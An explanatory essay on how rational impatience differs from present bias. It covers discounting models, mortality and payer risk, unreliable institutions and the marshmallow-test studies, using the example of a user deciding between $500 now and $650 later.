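# Rational impatience and present bias: how an AI assistant can tell them apart before it advises waiting

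## What impatience is, and the different ways it can be reasonable

Economists call a decision intertemporal when it trades something now against something later, as saving, studying and borrowing do. In such decisions, people often take a smaller reward because it comes sooner. Much of the research treats this as a weakness, but other work, scattered across economics, biology and the study of poverty, finds good reasons for it.

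Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to take $500 now or $650 in a year. Waiting earns $150, or 30%, a return that hardly any safe investment pays. A person's *implied interest rate* is the yearly return at which they would be indifferent between the sooner and the later reward. If the user still wants the $500, their implied interest rate is above 30%, but this one choice doesn't show how far above, since they might be willing to wait for $660 or only for $2,000.

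She may also be right to take the $500 now. She might never receive the $650, because the payer defaults or she dies first (collection risk). Or her rent may be due on Friday, so that a year without the $500 costs her more than $150 (a waiting cost). *Rational impatience* is a preference for the sooner reward that follows from the person's own goals, reasonable beliefs and real constraints. *Present bias* is extra weight on the immediate moment that makes people abandon plans they made for themselves, even though they have learned nothing new. A user with either could send the assistant the same message.

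### Discounting

*Discounting* means valuing a reward less the later it comes, and it is steep when the value falls fast. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses the word for any reason to care less about a future outcome, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and keeps "time preference" for wanting satisfaction itself sooner rather than later. A user who takes the $500 because the payer seems unreliable is discounting in this sense, but may have little or no time preference.

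Economists came to treat different reasons for impatience as one. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae traced saving and spending to several motives, including the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Paul Samuelson's 1937 model combined all such motives into one number, the discount rate. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the model requires, and he denied that it had any connection with welfare. Economists adopted it anyway, both to describe choices and to judge them.

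In Samuelson's model a reward t years away carries the weight

D(t) = δᵗ

where δ (delta) is usually a little below 1. With δ at 0.95, $650 in a year is worth 0.95 × 650 = $617.50 today, and the user waits. (This counts every dollar as one unit of satisfaction on the day it arrives, an assumption that turns out to matter a good deal.) The $500 wins only if δ is under 500/650, or about 0.77. Take δ = 0.7. The $650 is then worth $455, so the user takes the $500. Push both payments a year further off and the comparison is $350 against $318.50, and she still wants the earlier one. This person is very impatient and perfectly consistent. With exponential weights like these, the relative value of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so the mere passing of time never upsets a plan.

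### Preference reversal

People do upset their own plans, and economists have added a second number to describe it. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, a long review of the field, set out the usual version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later date

Here β (beta), also below 1, is a penalty on everything that isn't immediate. It applies in full at the first step away from the present and doesn't grow after that. With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.95, the user's choice looks like this:

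| The offer, as the user sees it today | Value of the $500 | Value of the $650 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 now or $650 in one year | $500 | 0.7 × 0.95 × 650 = $432.25 | $500 |
| $500 in one year or $650 in two years | 0.7 × 0.95 × 500 = $332.50 | 0.7 × 0.95² × 650 = $410.64 | $650 |

If the money is a year off, she prefers to wait for the $650, and she might sincerely promise to. Then the year passes, the top row applies, and she takes the $500. This is a *preference reversal*, which means choosing the larger, later reward when both are distant but the smaller one when it is immediate. When both are distant, β multiplies both sums and cancels out, so the choice depends on δ, and at this δ a return of about 5% a year is enough for her to wait. When the $500 is immediate, β reduces only the $650, and she needs a return of about 50%. Any later sum between roughly $526 and $752 produces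 the reversal. She would wait for more than that even if she could have the $500 immediately, and she wouldn't wait for less at any distance.

A preference reversal doesn't prove present bias on its own. In *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, a mathematical treatment of foraging animals, Fawcett, McNamara and Houston point out that researchers use "reversal" for two different observations. In the first, a subject chooses differently when asked separately about short delays and long delays. In the second, a subject chooses, waits a while, and changes its mind. Whether the change of mind makes sense depends on what the subject has learned in the meantime. An animal that can see both rewards still in place has reason to recalculate, but one that has learned nothing new should stick to its original choice. Similarly, a user who meant to wait has reason to reconsider after hearing that the payer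 has laid off half its staff.

Even the preference reversal in the table, seen across separate questions, can result from the best policy. An animal that repeatedly meets the same two options, with no danger of losing either, should pick whichever yields more food per minute. Two units of food after one minute beat five units after four minutes, because the rates are 2 and 1.25 units a minute. If both delays grow by ten minutes, the larger reward wins, at 5/14 against 2/11. Maximising the rate of gain is enough to produce the reversal. In a one-off choice, where the animal could be feeding elsewhere and might lose the reward while it waits, Fawcett and colleagues find that extra delay can instead shift the best choice toward the sooner reward. They conclude that exponential discounting, supposedly the mark of a rational chooser, is optimal only in restricted circumstances.

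### What the experiments record

Researchers mostly measure impatience with offers much like the user's. Cohen and colleagues call these "money earlier or later" tasks, and found them in more than 60% of the 222 publications they collected. In a common format, the participant works down a list of choices: $500 now or $520 in a year, $500 now or $540 in a year, and so on. Someone who turns down $640 in a year but accepts $660 has an implied interest rate between 28% and 32%. People tend to look more patient when they fill in the later amount themselves than when they choose between ready-made options.

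Inferring how a person feels about time from the choices on the list requires assumptions, and Cohen and colleagues show how shaky these are. Nearly 90% of the publications assumed, openly or not, that people spend money on the day they receive it. But in the standard economic model of lifetime spending, a $100 windfall at age 20 raises spending by about $5 a year, or a penny a day, so changing the payment date hardly affects what the person consumes or when. In an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, more than half of the participants who took a cheque immediately instead of a larger one two weeks later then waited more than two weeks to cash it.

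The choice also depends on whether the user can borrow. If she can borrow at 10%, she should wait for the $650 however impatient she is, because she can borrow $500 today, repay $550 in a year and keep $100. If she takes the $500 anyway, she may not have worked this out, or she may know that no one would lend to her.

Nor does each extra dollar bring the same satisfaction as the last. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, $650 brings only 14% more of it than $500 does. A user who is exactly indifferent between the two payments then requires a 14% return in satisfaction, and the 30% figure overstates her impatience about twofold. (The effect fades for someone whose other spending dwarfs the payment.)

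Some apparent impatience is probably just difficulty with the arithmetic. In money experiments, people typically look extremely impatient over short delays and much less impatient per month over long ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) asked people to value amounts that involved no delay, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. Participants marked the money down too much when it shrank once or twice and too little when it shrank many times, which produces the same hyperbolic shape. Fitting the beta-delta model to these answers gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. A cleaner test is to add the same delay to both payments and see whether people's choices change, because the tasks without delay produced no similar effect.

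### Four questions about one choice

Arguments about impatience often answer one question and then draw a conclusion about another. If the user takes the $500, one can ask:

- Is the behaviour adaptive? An *adaptive response* is behaviour that evolution or learning has fitted to an environment, and it may or may not serve the person's goals now.
- Is it rational, given her beliefs and goals?
- Are those beliefs accurate?
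- Does the choice leave her better off?

Whether a person's impatience is rational depends on that person's own standards, and a formula is a poor substitute for them. Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from Samuelson's model generally don't think they made a mistake, and needn't be violating any principle they think they should follow.

Adaptive behaviour can fail economists' tests of rationality. Gigerenzer, in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, describes animals that occasionally try a poorer source of food to check whether conditions have changed. Their choices look inconsistent, but the habit serves them well. Conversely, a user who takes the $500 so that she can sing on her choir's last tour may be entirely rational yet gain nothing that natural selection would favour.

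A response can also suit the environment where someone learned it and still rest on a false belief. Someone who grew up among people who rarely kept their word may have learned to assume that promised money doesn't come. That assumption worked as a rule for that neighbourhood, but it is wrong about a payer who has never missed a payment.

Whether an adaptive response helps someone depends on their current circumstances. *Individual differences in decision-making*, a study that draws on a long-running English survey of ageing, proposes that people who live through scarcity shift toward consuming what is at hand, and that this habit becomes harmful if they later live amid plenty. A user with this habit and a healthy bank balance takes the $500 and ends up $150 worse off. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* reports a compatible result from three decision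 tasks. Impulsive choice could be advantageous when the environment was more volatile than expected, and any fault lay in a mismatch between the environment an agent had adapted to and the one it faced. People can also readjust. In *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity* (Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025), participants chose crops in a farming simulator, and their choices revealed time preferences that shortened under sudden losses of resources and lengthened without them.

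Calling present-oriented behaviour "adaptive" is therefore a stronger and stranger claim than calling it "understandable". Pepper and Nettle argue that such behaviour is an appropriate response to deprivation, but in *Strengths, altered investment, risk management, and other elaborations on the behavioural constellation* (2017), they list the assumption that it is adaptive among the common misperceptions of their view.

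Small changes to the offer illustrate the remaining pairs. In the first version, the user reads a convincing but false report that the payer is bankrupt and takes the $500. Her choice is rational, but her belief is inaccurate. In the second, the payer has an even chance of collapse, which makes the $650 worth $325 on average. She sensibly takes the $500, but the payer survives, and she is $150 worse off through bad luck. In the third, she knows that the money is safe, has no pressing use for it and had planned to wait, but takes the $500 and regrets it. Her beliefs were all accurate, but her choice still left her worse off. Only this last user looks like a case of present bias.

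### What it means to correct impatience

An assistant can correct a user's impatience only if it rests on an error. If she wants her money now because she wrongly thinks the payer is bankrupt, the assistant can tell her that the payer is solvent, and she may then decide to wait without being persuaded. If she needs the money on Friday, there may be nothing to correct. An assistant that tries to make her more patient anyway can do so in several ways, which differ greatly in how much say they leave her.

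An assistant can recommend waiting and give its reasons, which the user can weigh or ignore, but the way it words the offer can also affect her choice. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries on choices between money now and money later, with amounts converted into local currencies. They looked for inconsistencies such as taking $500 now rather than waiting twelve months for an extra $50, but also choosing to wait twelve months for $550 rather than pay $50 to have the money now, even though the payments are identical in both versions. Inconsistencies of this general kind turned up across the sample. Cohen and colleagues report that people also choose more patiently when the offer gives a calendar date instead of a length of delay, or when it states that taking the money now means getting nothing later ("$10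 today and $0 next week"). Any wording the assistant uses may therefore influence the choice, even if nobody meant it to.

An assistant that handles payments could make the later date the default, so that she gets the $650 unless she objects. Framing and defaults are both *nudges*, changes that steer a choice without removing options.

Or the assistant could accept the $650 for her, in which case her own discounting might play no part. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a questionnaire psychologists use to measure people's discounting. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of a human comparison group. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters and made one with 8 billion more patient. A user who lets such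 a system decide replaces her own discount rate with one that can change with the model and the prompt.

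## Risk of death as a reason not to wait

The user who takes $500 now instead of $650 in a year may die before the year is over. The risk of death is one of the oldest explanations of impatience (it was on John Rae's list) and the easiest to quantify. It explains almost none of the impatience that researchers measure over a single year, except in people who are very old or gravely ill, but it can explain a good deal over twenty years.

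### How a hazard adds to a discount rate

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something destroys a delayed reward. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate it with a blackbird that waits beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which don't care about ripeness, may arrive first and eat all the fruit. If the hazard rate is always h, the berries survive each short step of the wait with probability 1 − h × (length of the step). As the steps shrink, the product of these probabilities approaches e^(−hT), which is the chance that the berries last until time T. With a hazard rate of 0.1 a day and a wait of five days, that chance is about 61%, so the bird should treat ripe berries in five days as worth about 61% of ripe berries now.

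A person may never collect a delayed reward because she dies, someone steals it or the payer goes bankrupt. All of these count toward her collection risk. If the events are independent, their hazard rates add up, so a yearly hazard of 1% for death and 4% for bankruptcy gives a total of 5%.

Menahem Yaari brought the risk of death into the economic theory of saving in 1965. Let the person also care less about later satisfaction for its own sake, at a constant rate ρ (rho), so that satisfaction t years away has the weight e^(−ρt). She enjoys it only if she is alive, and the chance of that is e^(−ht). Multiplying the two gives

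D(t) = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

A person's hazard rate, her yearly risk of death, adds to her discount rate. Someone with a time preference of 3% a year and a 2% yearly risk of death makes the same choices as an immortal with a time preference of 5%. An outside observer sees only the total, as Halevy (2005) points out in *Diminishing Impatience*.

This version of the formula assumes that the reward is worthless to her if she dies before receiving it, which is more plausible for a holiday than for a cheque. If her daughter would get the $650 instead, and she values that as much as getting it herself, the risk of her own death gives her no reason to take the $500.

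### When the hazard is unknown

A constant, known hazard produces exponential discounting, so it can't explain why people give impatient answers about near dates and patient ones about distant dates. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that ignorance of the hazard could. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, walks through the argument. The hazard is still constant, but the person doesn't know its value, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

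p(h) = (1/k) e^(−h/k)

She thinks low hazards likelier than high ones and rules nothing out. For each possible h, her chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ht). Averaging over all of them, with the integral running from zero to infinity, gives

D(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The average of these exponential curves is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to the choices of people and pigeons. The average isn't exponential because high-hazard cases tend to end early, leaving mostly safe ones. In Said's example, a deal that has lasted 80 months is probably sound and will probably last to 100.

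Take k = 1 a year. (This is a rather murderous world, in which she gives herself an even chance of lasting the year.) She has no time preference at all, and someone offers her $100, or $150 one year later:

| The offer, as she sees it today | Value of the $100 | Value of the $150 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $150 in one year | $100 | 150/2 = $75 | $100 |
| $100 in ten years or $150 in eleven years | 100/11 = $9.09 | 150/12 = $12.50 | $150 |

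Her answers reverse just as the present-biased user's did. But if she is still alive after ten years, she has evidence that her hazard is low, because people with high hazards seldom live that long. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs still follow an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + 10k), which is 1/11, or about 9% a year. Her chance of living one more year is now 11/12, which makes the $150 worth $137.50, so she waits as she planned, whereas a present-biased person would have taken the $100.

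So her reversal between two questions asked on the same day, like that of the foraging animals, doesn't show that she is inconsistent. Halevy shows that this holds well beyond Sozou's case. A person who updates on having survived, and whose own time preference is constant, never has a reason to abandon her plan, whether her hazard rises, falls or stays the same.

The same result limits what Sozou's model can explain. The economist Robert Strotz described people who save for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that the model can't account for them, and argue that it predicts the opposite, since someone whose reward has lasted this long should be more willing to go on waiting. She would be more willing to accept a new year-long wait, but her preference between the two payments in the table doesn't change. The later payment is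 worth 1.375 times the earlier one whether she values them today, in five years or in ten, because she already allowed for surviving when she first compared them.

Her mistake, if she made one, would be to still value the $150 at $75 after surviving the ten years, as though she had learned nothing from surviving. Someone could exploit that by charging her a few dollars today to swap the $100 in ten years for the $150 in eleven, and then charging her again in ten years to swap back.

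This reasoning holds only if she can use the past ten years to judge the risk in the year ahead. She can if the danger lies in her own body or in one payer she has watched all that time. But suppose that in year ten a stranger offers her $100 now or $150 in a year, and she knows as little about his reliability as she knew about everyone's at the start. Then k is 1 again, the $150 is worth $75, and she takes the $100. This would look exactly like a broken plan to a researcher who had noted her earlier willingness to wait.

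Sozou's model fits the risk of death poorly. Halevy proves that a person who keeps to her plans can look more patient about distant dates only if the hazard falls with time, and the human hazard of death rises after childhood. His remedy is to let people be unsure how frail they are. Surviving each year is then weak evidence that a person is less frail than she thought, which can outweigh the effect of a year of ageing. If her beliefs about frailty follow an exponential distribution, this works only when the yearly hazard she expects at the outset exceeds the proportional rate at which ageing raises it each year. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, or grow about 9% a year, so she would have to start out expecting a yearly hazard of death of around 9% or more, which few adults have reason to expect.

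Doubt about payment is a better fit. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports an experiment in which people's estimates of the chance of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay. Those whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. How steeply people discounted delayed money was not significantly related to how they valued gambles with stated odds. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, take this to mean that disliking risk is different from expecting risk to grow with delay. It is the expectation that matters for waiting. The experiment doesn't show whether people discount because they doubt the payment, or say they doubt it because they don't want to wait.

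### Poverty, control and mortality

In *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, Pepper and Nettle (2017) use the risk of death to explain why poorer people behave, on average, in more present-oriented ways. They argue that people with little money or status have less control over what happens to them, so they can't count as much on receiving a reward they put off. Pepper and Nettle therefore don't see living more for the present as a pathology or a failure of willpower.

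Pepper and Nettle's illustration is extrinsic mortality, the part of the risk of death that a person's own behaviour can't change. For example, two smokers would each get most of the benefit of quitting after the age of 65. One has a 90% chance of living that long if she quits. The other works in a dangerous trade and breathes worse air, so his chance is 60%. Quitting is as unpleasant for him as for her, but he can expect only two thirds of the benefit. If he keeps smoking for that reason, he adds an avoidable risk to the ones he can't avoid, and his life expectancy falls further. Pepper and Nettle emphasise this kind of feedback, through which small initial disadvantages can grow, become fixed early in life and pass from one generation to the next.

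In the same journal, two commentators accepted the argument about control but rejected mortality as the main mechanism. They compared measurements of discounting from 53 countries with World Health Organization death rates for people aged 15 to 50. On average, people were indifferent between a sum in a year and 46% of that sum today, which implies an annual interest rate of about 117%. Their average risk of dying within the year was 0.148%, so someone concerned only with that risk would want about 0.148% interest for waiting. Mortality therefore accounts for about 0.13% of the observed discounting (0.148 divided by 117), or 0.19% using continuous rates. For the fear of death alone to produce such choices, people would have to put their risk of dying within the year at 54%, about 365 times the true figure.

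The commentators did find that people in countries with higher mortality discounted future rewards more, with a correlation of 0.36. Mortality can therefore correlate with impatience even if the chance of dying before a reward arrives is far too small to cause it. Countries where people die young also tend to have unstable incomes and unreliable institutions, and either could explain the correlation.

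If only death could keep the user from getting the $650, taking the $500 would make sense only if her chance of surviving the year were below 77%, the same threshold as for δ. That means a yearly risk of death of more than about 23%, which is roughly the risk for someone in their mid-nineties in a rich country. If a healthy thirty-year-old says "I might be dead by then", an assistant can reasonably suspect that something else is behind the choice.

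The risk of death matters more over decades because it compounds. At 2% a year, a person has only a 67% chance of being alive in twenty years, so a reward that far off must be 50% larger to be worth the wait. The benefits of giving up smoking or staying in education can take that long to arrive, and these choices are closer to the ones Pepper and Nettle care about than questions about money next year. But at the average risk in the commentators' data, 97% of people would still be alive after twenty years. Mortality is a strong reason for impatience only where the danger is many times the average for adults under 50, or where people believe it is.

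Pepper and Nettle denied calling the behaviour adaptive or optimal. In the same reply, they said that they had simplified their account for teaching purposes and had never meant mortality to be the whole explanation. This meets the objection but makes the theory harder to refute, because if any loss of control can shorten people's time horizons, the theory can survive the failure of one mechanism fairly easily. To test it, researchers need to measure each kind of uncertainty separately.

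### Do people with less time left wait less?

*Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, by Sunde, Falk and Hermle, is the largest study of the question, using a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each person answered five linked hypothetical questions about choosing between €100 today and a larger sum in twelve months, and rated from 0 to 10 their willingness to give something up today to benefit more later. Sunde and colleagues combined these answers into one score and matched it with the life expectancy that United Nations life tables give for someone of that person's age, sex and country.

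Sunde and colleagues compared age groups across countries, because comparing only long-lived countries with short-lived ones would mix life expectancy with everything else that differs between them. They asked, in effect, whether the gap in patience between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds differs between South Africa and the United States in the way that the gap in remaining years would predict. They found that it did, with ten more years of life expectancy going with 16.3% of a standard deviation more patience (margin of error about 9% to 23%). Controlling for education, income, religion and language barely changed the estimate. Life expectancy had no significant association with willingness to take risks, altruism or trust, but people who could expect to live longer were also somewhat readier to return a favour.

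Earlier studies disagreed about whether patience rises with age, falls or stays flat. In this survey it fell steadily with age. But when Sunde and colleagues compared people with the same number of years left to live, patience rose until about 60 and then levelled off. Some of the apparent effect of age is therefore probably due to having less time left.

At the very end of life, people with the fewest years left look more patient again. Sunde and colleagues suspect selective survival: patient people look after themselves, so they make up more of those who reach a very old age. They simulated a population in which patience lowers the risk of dying and got a similar curve. In this explanation, patience affects survival, as well as the other way round.

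Sunde and colleagues present the link between life expectancy and patience as a correlation. It is also hard to explain as people calculating their odds of survival, because most of the patience score comes from questions about a twelve-month delay. For a 30-year-old, ten extra years of life expectancy change the chance of surviving that delay by a fraction of a percentage point. If longer lives do make people more patient, they must do so in some other way, such as through better health or a general habit of planning ahead.

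Trust in institutions might also explain differences in patience. People who rated their country's institutions more highly were more patient, by about 1.5% of a standard deviation for every ten points on a 100-point index. Sunde and colleagues write that people who had lived under better institutions were also more patient, but their own estimates show a slightly negative link that is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for life expectancy hardly changed when they controlled for either measure.

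National life tables give little information about any one person's risk of death. Aaron Lukaszewski and Joseph Manson used a more individual measure, the risk ratings that American life insurers had given their customers. *People who are more likely to die seem to care less about the future* (Hedrih, 2025) describes their two samples of 273 and 402 recent policy buyers. Everyone in the second sample had a medical examination for the policy. In both samples, people with worse ratings were more impulsive, less conscientious and less concerned about future consequences, after adjusting for age, sex and tobacco use.

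Lukaszewski and Manson also asked people how long they expected to live, and the answers did not correlate with the insurers' ratings. People who expected to die young did resemble the high-risk group in personality, but they tended to report harsh or chaotic childhoods. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people discount the future because they know their own risk. The insurers' ratings may reflect bodily signs that people respond to unconsciously, but it is at least as likely that careless people damage their health and get worse ratings as a result. The samples also exclude people whom insurers turned down and people too present-oriented to buy life insurance.

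In surveys Halevy cites, people estimated their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately, but overestimated their chance of surviving from that age to an older one. A group's estimates can be right on average even when its members have little idea who among them will die first.

Other studies give less clear evidence. Lee, DeBruine and Jones (2018), in *Individual-specific mortality is associated with how individuals evaluate future discounting decisions*, found that people in countries with shorter life expectancy were more likely to take an immediate reward. Despite the title, their measure of mortality was a national average, so the study can't separate the risk of early death from the other hardships of living in a poor country. Chao and colleagues (2009) surveyed residents of townships around Durban in South Africa, where the risk of early death was high. They found a U-shaped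 relationship, in which people who thought their survival very unlikely discounted steeply, but so did people who thought it very likely. Yaari's formula predicts steep discounting only in the first group.

In *Thinking about death reduces delay discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel (2015) had some participants think about their own death and others about dental pain. Those who had thought about death were then more willing to wait for money. This result counts against the idea that any reminder of mortality makes people less willing to wait. It is weaker evidence about Yaari's argument, because briefly thinking about death doesn't change anyone's risk of dying. The exercise may just have made participants think about what they would leave behind.

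### A terminal illness and a pension

Now suppose the user has a disease that kills half of patients within a year. She should take the $500, just as she should when the payer has an even chance of collapse. A standard questionnaire would record steep discounting, but an assistant that told her to be patient would be giving her bad advice.

Her illness doesn't justify every kind of impatience. If she is offered $500 now or $550 in two weeks, the same hazard gives her a 97% chance of being alive in two weeks. That makes the $550 worth about $536, so as far as the risk of death goes she should wait. A constant hazard reduces a payment's value only slightly over a short delay and a lot over a long one, whereas present bias reduces it a lot even over a short delay. A terminal illness doesn't always favour the earlier payment, either. If she wants the money for her children, and the payer would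 pay her estate, the $650 may be the better choice even though she is unlikely to live to receive it.

A pension shows the effect of much smaller risks. Suppose someone can draw $10,000 a year from age 65 or $14,000 a year from 70, and either pension stops when she dies. Waiting costs her $50,000 by 70, which the extra $4,000 a year makes up by the time she is 82 and a half. Let r be the sum of her yearly rate of time preference and a constant yearly hazard of death. At 65, the early pension is worth 10,000/r and the later one 14,000 × e^(−5r)/r. The two are equal when e^(5r) = 1.4, or when r is about 6.7%.

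If she has no time preference, she should therefore claim early if her yearly hazard is above 6.7%, which corresponds to expecting about 15 more years of life. With a time preference of 3%, a hazard of 3.7% is enough. Either figure is far below the 23% that she needed to justify taking the $500, and within reach of a 65-year-old with heart disease. (Real hazards start lower than this and climb with age, so the thresholds are rough.)

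The sum leaves out the protection that waiting gives her if she outlives her savings. The pension lasts for life, and an extra $4,000 a year may matter much more at 95, with her savings gone, than it would have at 66. The sum also relies on her own estimate of her risk of dying. If she says that nobody in her family lives past seventy, she may be describing an inherited heart condition or a few uncles who happened to die young. Given what she believes, claiming early is rational in either case, but if the deaths were chance and she lives to 90, it will have cost her $30,000.

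## Broken promises and unreliable institutions

Even a user in perfect health may never receive the $650, because the payer may not pay. If the chance of payment is p, waiting brings her p × $650 on average, so the break-even chance is 77%, the same as for survival. A risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the average, should take the $500 if she thinks the chance of payment is lower than that.

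The threshold depends on her circumstances. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, she needs about an 88% chance of being paid, because a gamble between $650 and nothing is worth less to her than its average payout. If instead a payer in trouble would still pay half, a 54% chance of full payment is enough.

Doubt about a promise needn't grow with the delay. A constant hazard adds little risk over two weeks, but a payer who never meant to pay won't pay even after a delay that short. Suppose the user thinks there is a 70% chance that this payer's promises are good, whatever the date. Her doubt then reduces the value of every later payment by 30% and doesn't affect immediate money, exactly as a β of 0.7 does, so she gives the same answers as the present-biased user, including the preference reversal. Distrust therefore easily explains steep discounting over a very short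 delay, which is hard to attribute to the risk of death.

Inflation can hurt her even if the payer keeps the promise. If prices rise by 40% over the year, the $650 will buy only what $464 buys today. The break-even inflation rate is 30%. Taking the $500 helps only if she spends it soon or puts it into something that holds its value, such as a steadier currency, because cash loses value as fast as the promised payment does.

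Inflation and the risk of nonpayment can together justify taking the smaller sum now, even when neither would alone. With an 85% chance of payment and no inflation, the $650 is worth $552.50 on average, so she should wait. With certain payment and 15% inflation, it is worth about $565, so she should still wait. With both the risk and the inflation, it is worth about $480, so she should take the $500.

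### The marshmallow test with an unreliable adult

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues sat preschool children at Stanford in front of a treat and promised them a larger one if they waited. This marshmallow test became famous as a measure of self-control, partly because the children who had waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

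Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) point out in *Rational snacking* that waiting makes sense only for a child who believes that the second marshmallow will come and that nobody will take the first. They imagine a four-year-old in a crowded shelter who is used to theft and broken promises, and for whom "the only guaranteed treats are the ones you have already swallowed".

To test this, they recruited 28 children aged three and a half to nearly six and split them at random into two groups of 14. Each child began with an art project. The researcher offered a jar of worn crayons, or a new set of supplies if the child waited while she fetched it, and left the room for two and a half minutes. (The jar was deliberately hard to open, and every child waited.) She came back with a tray of new supplies for children in one group, but with nothing for those in the other, to whom she apologised and said she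 had made a mistake. She then did the same with stickers, so that each child had seen her keep two promises or break two.

Next she put a marshmallow in front of the child, promised two if it was still there when she returned, and stayed away for up to 15 minutes. Children who had seen her keep her promises waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds before the first lick or bite, while the others waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the second. The two groups didn't differ systematically in how contented or fidgety they looked or how much they smiled, so a bad mood probably doesn't explain the shorter waits.

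In earlier experiments, children with no evidence about whether the researcher was reliable had waited about six minutes. Children seem to have waited twice as long when she had kept her promises and half as long when she had broken them. Kidd and colleagues don't conclude that self-control is irrelevant, and five of the 14 children with a reliable researcher still ate early. The distrustful children were wrong about her, since she gave every child three more marshmallows at the end, whether or not they had waited.

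The study's sample of 28 children is very small. The University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature* reports that the researchers considered the effect strong enough to make a larger sample unnecessary. Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 2,000 tries, so it is reasonable to conclude that there is an effect. But the nine-minute figure is less reliable, because small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

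### Replications

Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 75 three- and four-year-olds in Minnesota. Children waited an average of 12 minutes and 14 seconds after kept promises, almost exactly as long as in Rochester, and 8 minutes and 55 seconds after broken ones. That difference is a little over a third of the one found in Rochester. Eighteen of the 25 children in the kept-promise group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with ten of 25 in the broken-promise group.

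A third group complicates the explanation. The researcher told these children that she was keeping the best supplies for herself, then brought them another set anyway. They had the shortest average wait, 6 minutes and 34 seconds, and only seven of 25 lasted to the end. If children cared only about whether things turned up, this group should have trusted her more than children who got nothing did.

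Pesch and Koenig also found that children in both groups she had let down shared fewer coins with her, but were no less willing to believe her about where objects were hidden. So the children may have been judging her goodwill, or punishing her for a lack of it, as well as estimating the odds of a second marshmallow. An adult who refuses to wait for money from a company that once cheated her may also have mixed motives.

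Other replications add less. Chaverri-Chaves, Conejo and colleagues (2022), in *Delay of Gratification in Costa Rican Preschoolers*, tested 67 children, of whom 63 still hadn't finished the treat after 12 minutes. Because so few finished it, the researchers instead compared how soon each child first touched it. The median was 33 seconds after a broken promise and 86 seconds after a kept one, but both groups touched it a median of five times. Touching the treat is evidence of temptation or restlessness more than of a decision to stop waiting. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a University of Michigan team repeated the Rochester procedure in 2020 with 60 children in their own schools and again found a smaller effect, with different results for boys and girls.

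In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025), five- and six-year-olds also waited longer when their partner, another child, promised to wait for the treat than when the partner sounded unsure. Together, these experiments make it very likely that evidence of reliability changes how long children wait, probably by less than nine minutes.

### What the later marshmallow studies add

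*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) examines whether waiting at age four predicts how a child turns out. It doesn't settle the question discussed here, though people often cite it as if it did. It used data on 918 American children who had taken a version of the test with a seven-minute limit. Among the 552 whose mothers hadn't completed college, each extra minute of waiting was associated with academic achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. The correlation was half the size of the original ones, some of which were based on as few as 35 children. Controlling for family background, early ability and the home environment reduced it by two thirds.

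The Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings* reports that Mischel's group had always said larger samples might show smaller effects. The weak relationship between waiting and self-control is more surprising. In the full sample, waiting correlated at 0.37 with a test of mathematical problem-solving and at only 0.22 to 0.30 with measures of attention, impulsivity and self-control.

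These results weaken the case that eating the marshmallow early shows a lasting weakness of character. They don't show that the early eaters distrusted the interviewer, because nobody varied her reliability or asked the children whether they believed her. The shrinking correlation isn't evidence for or against trust as an explanation either. If reliable parents make children both more patient and more successful, controlling for the home environment removes part of that influence along with the influence of books and income.

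### When a long wait is bad news

Nobody told the children in Rochester how long the researcher would be gone. In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013), Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argue that when someone doesn't know how long a wait will last, the expected time remaining can grow as the wait goes on. A person who set out to wait may then have good reason to stop.

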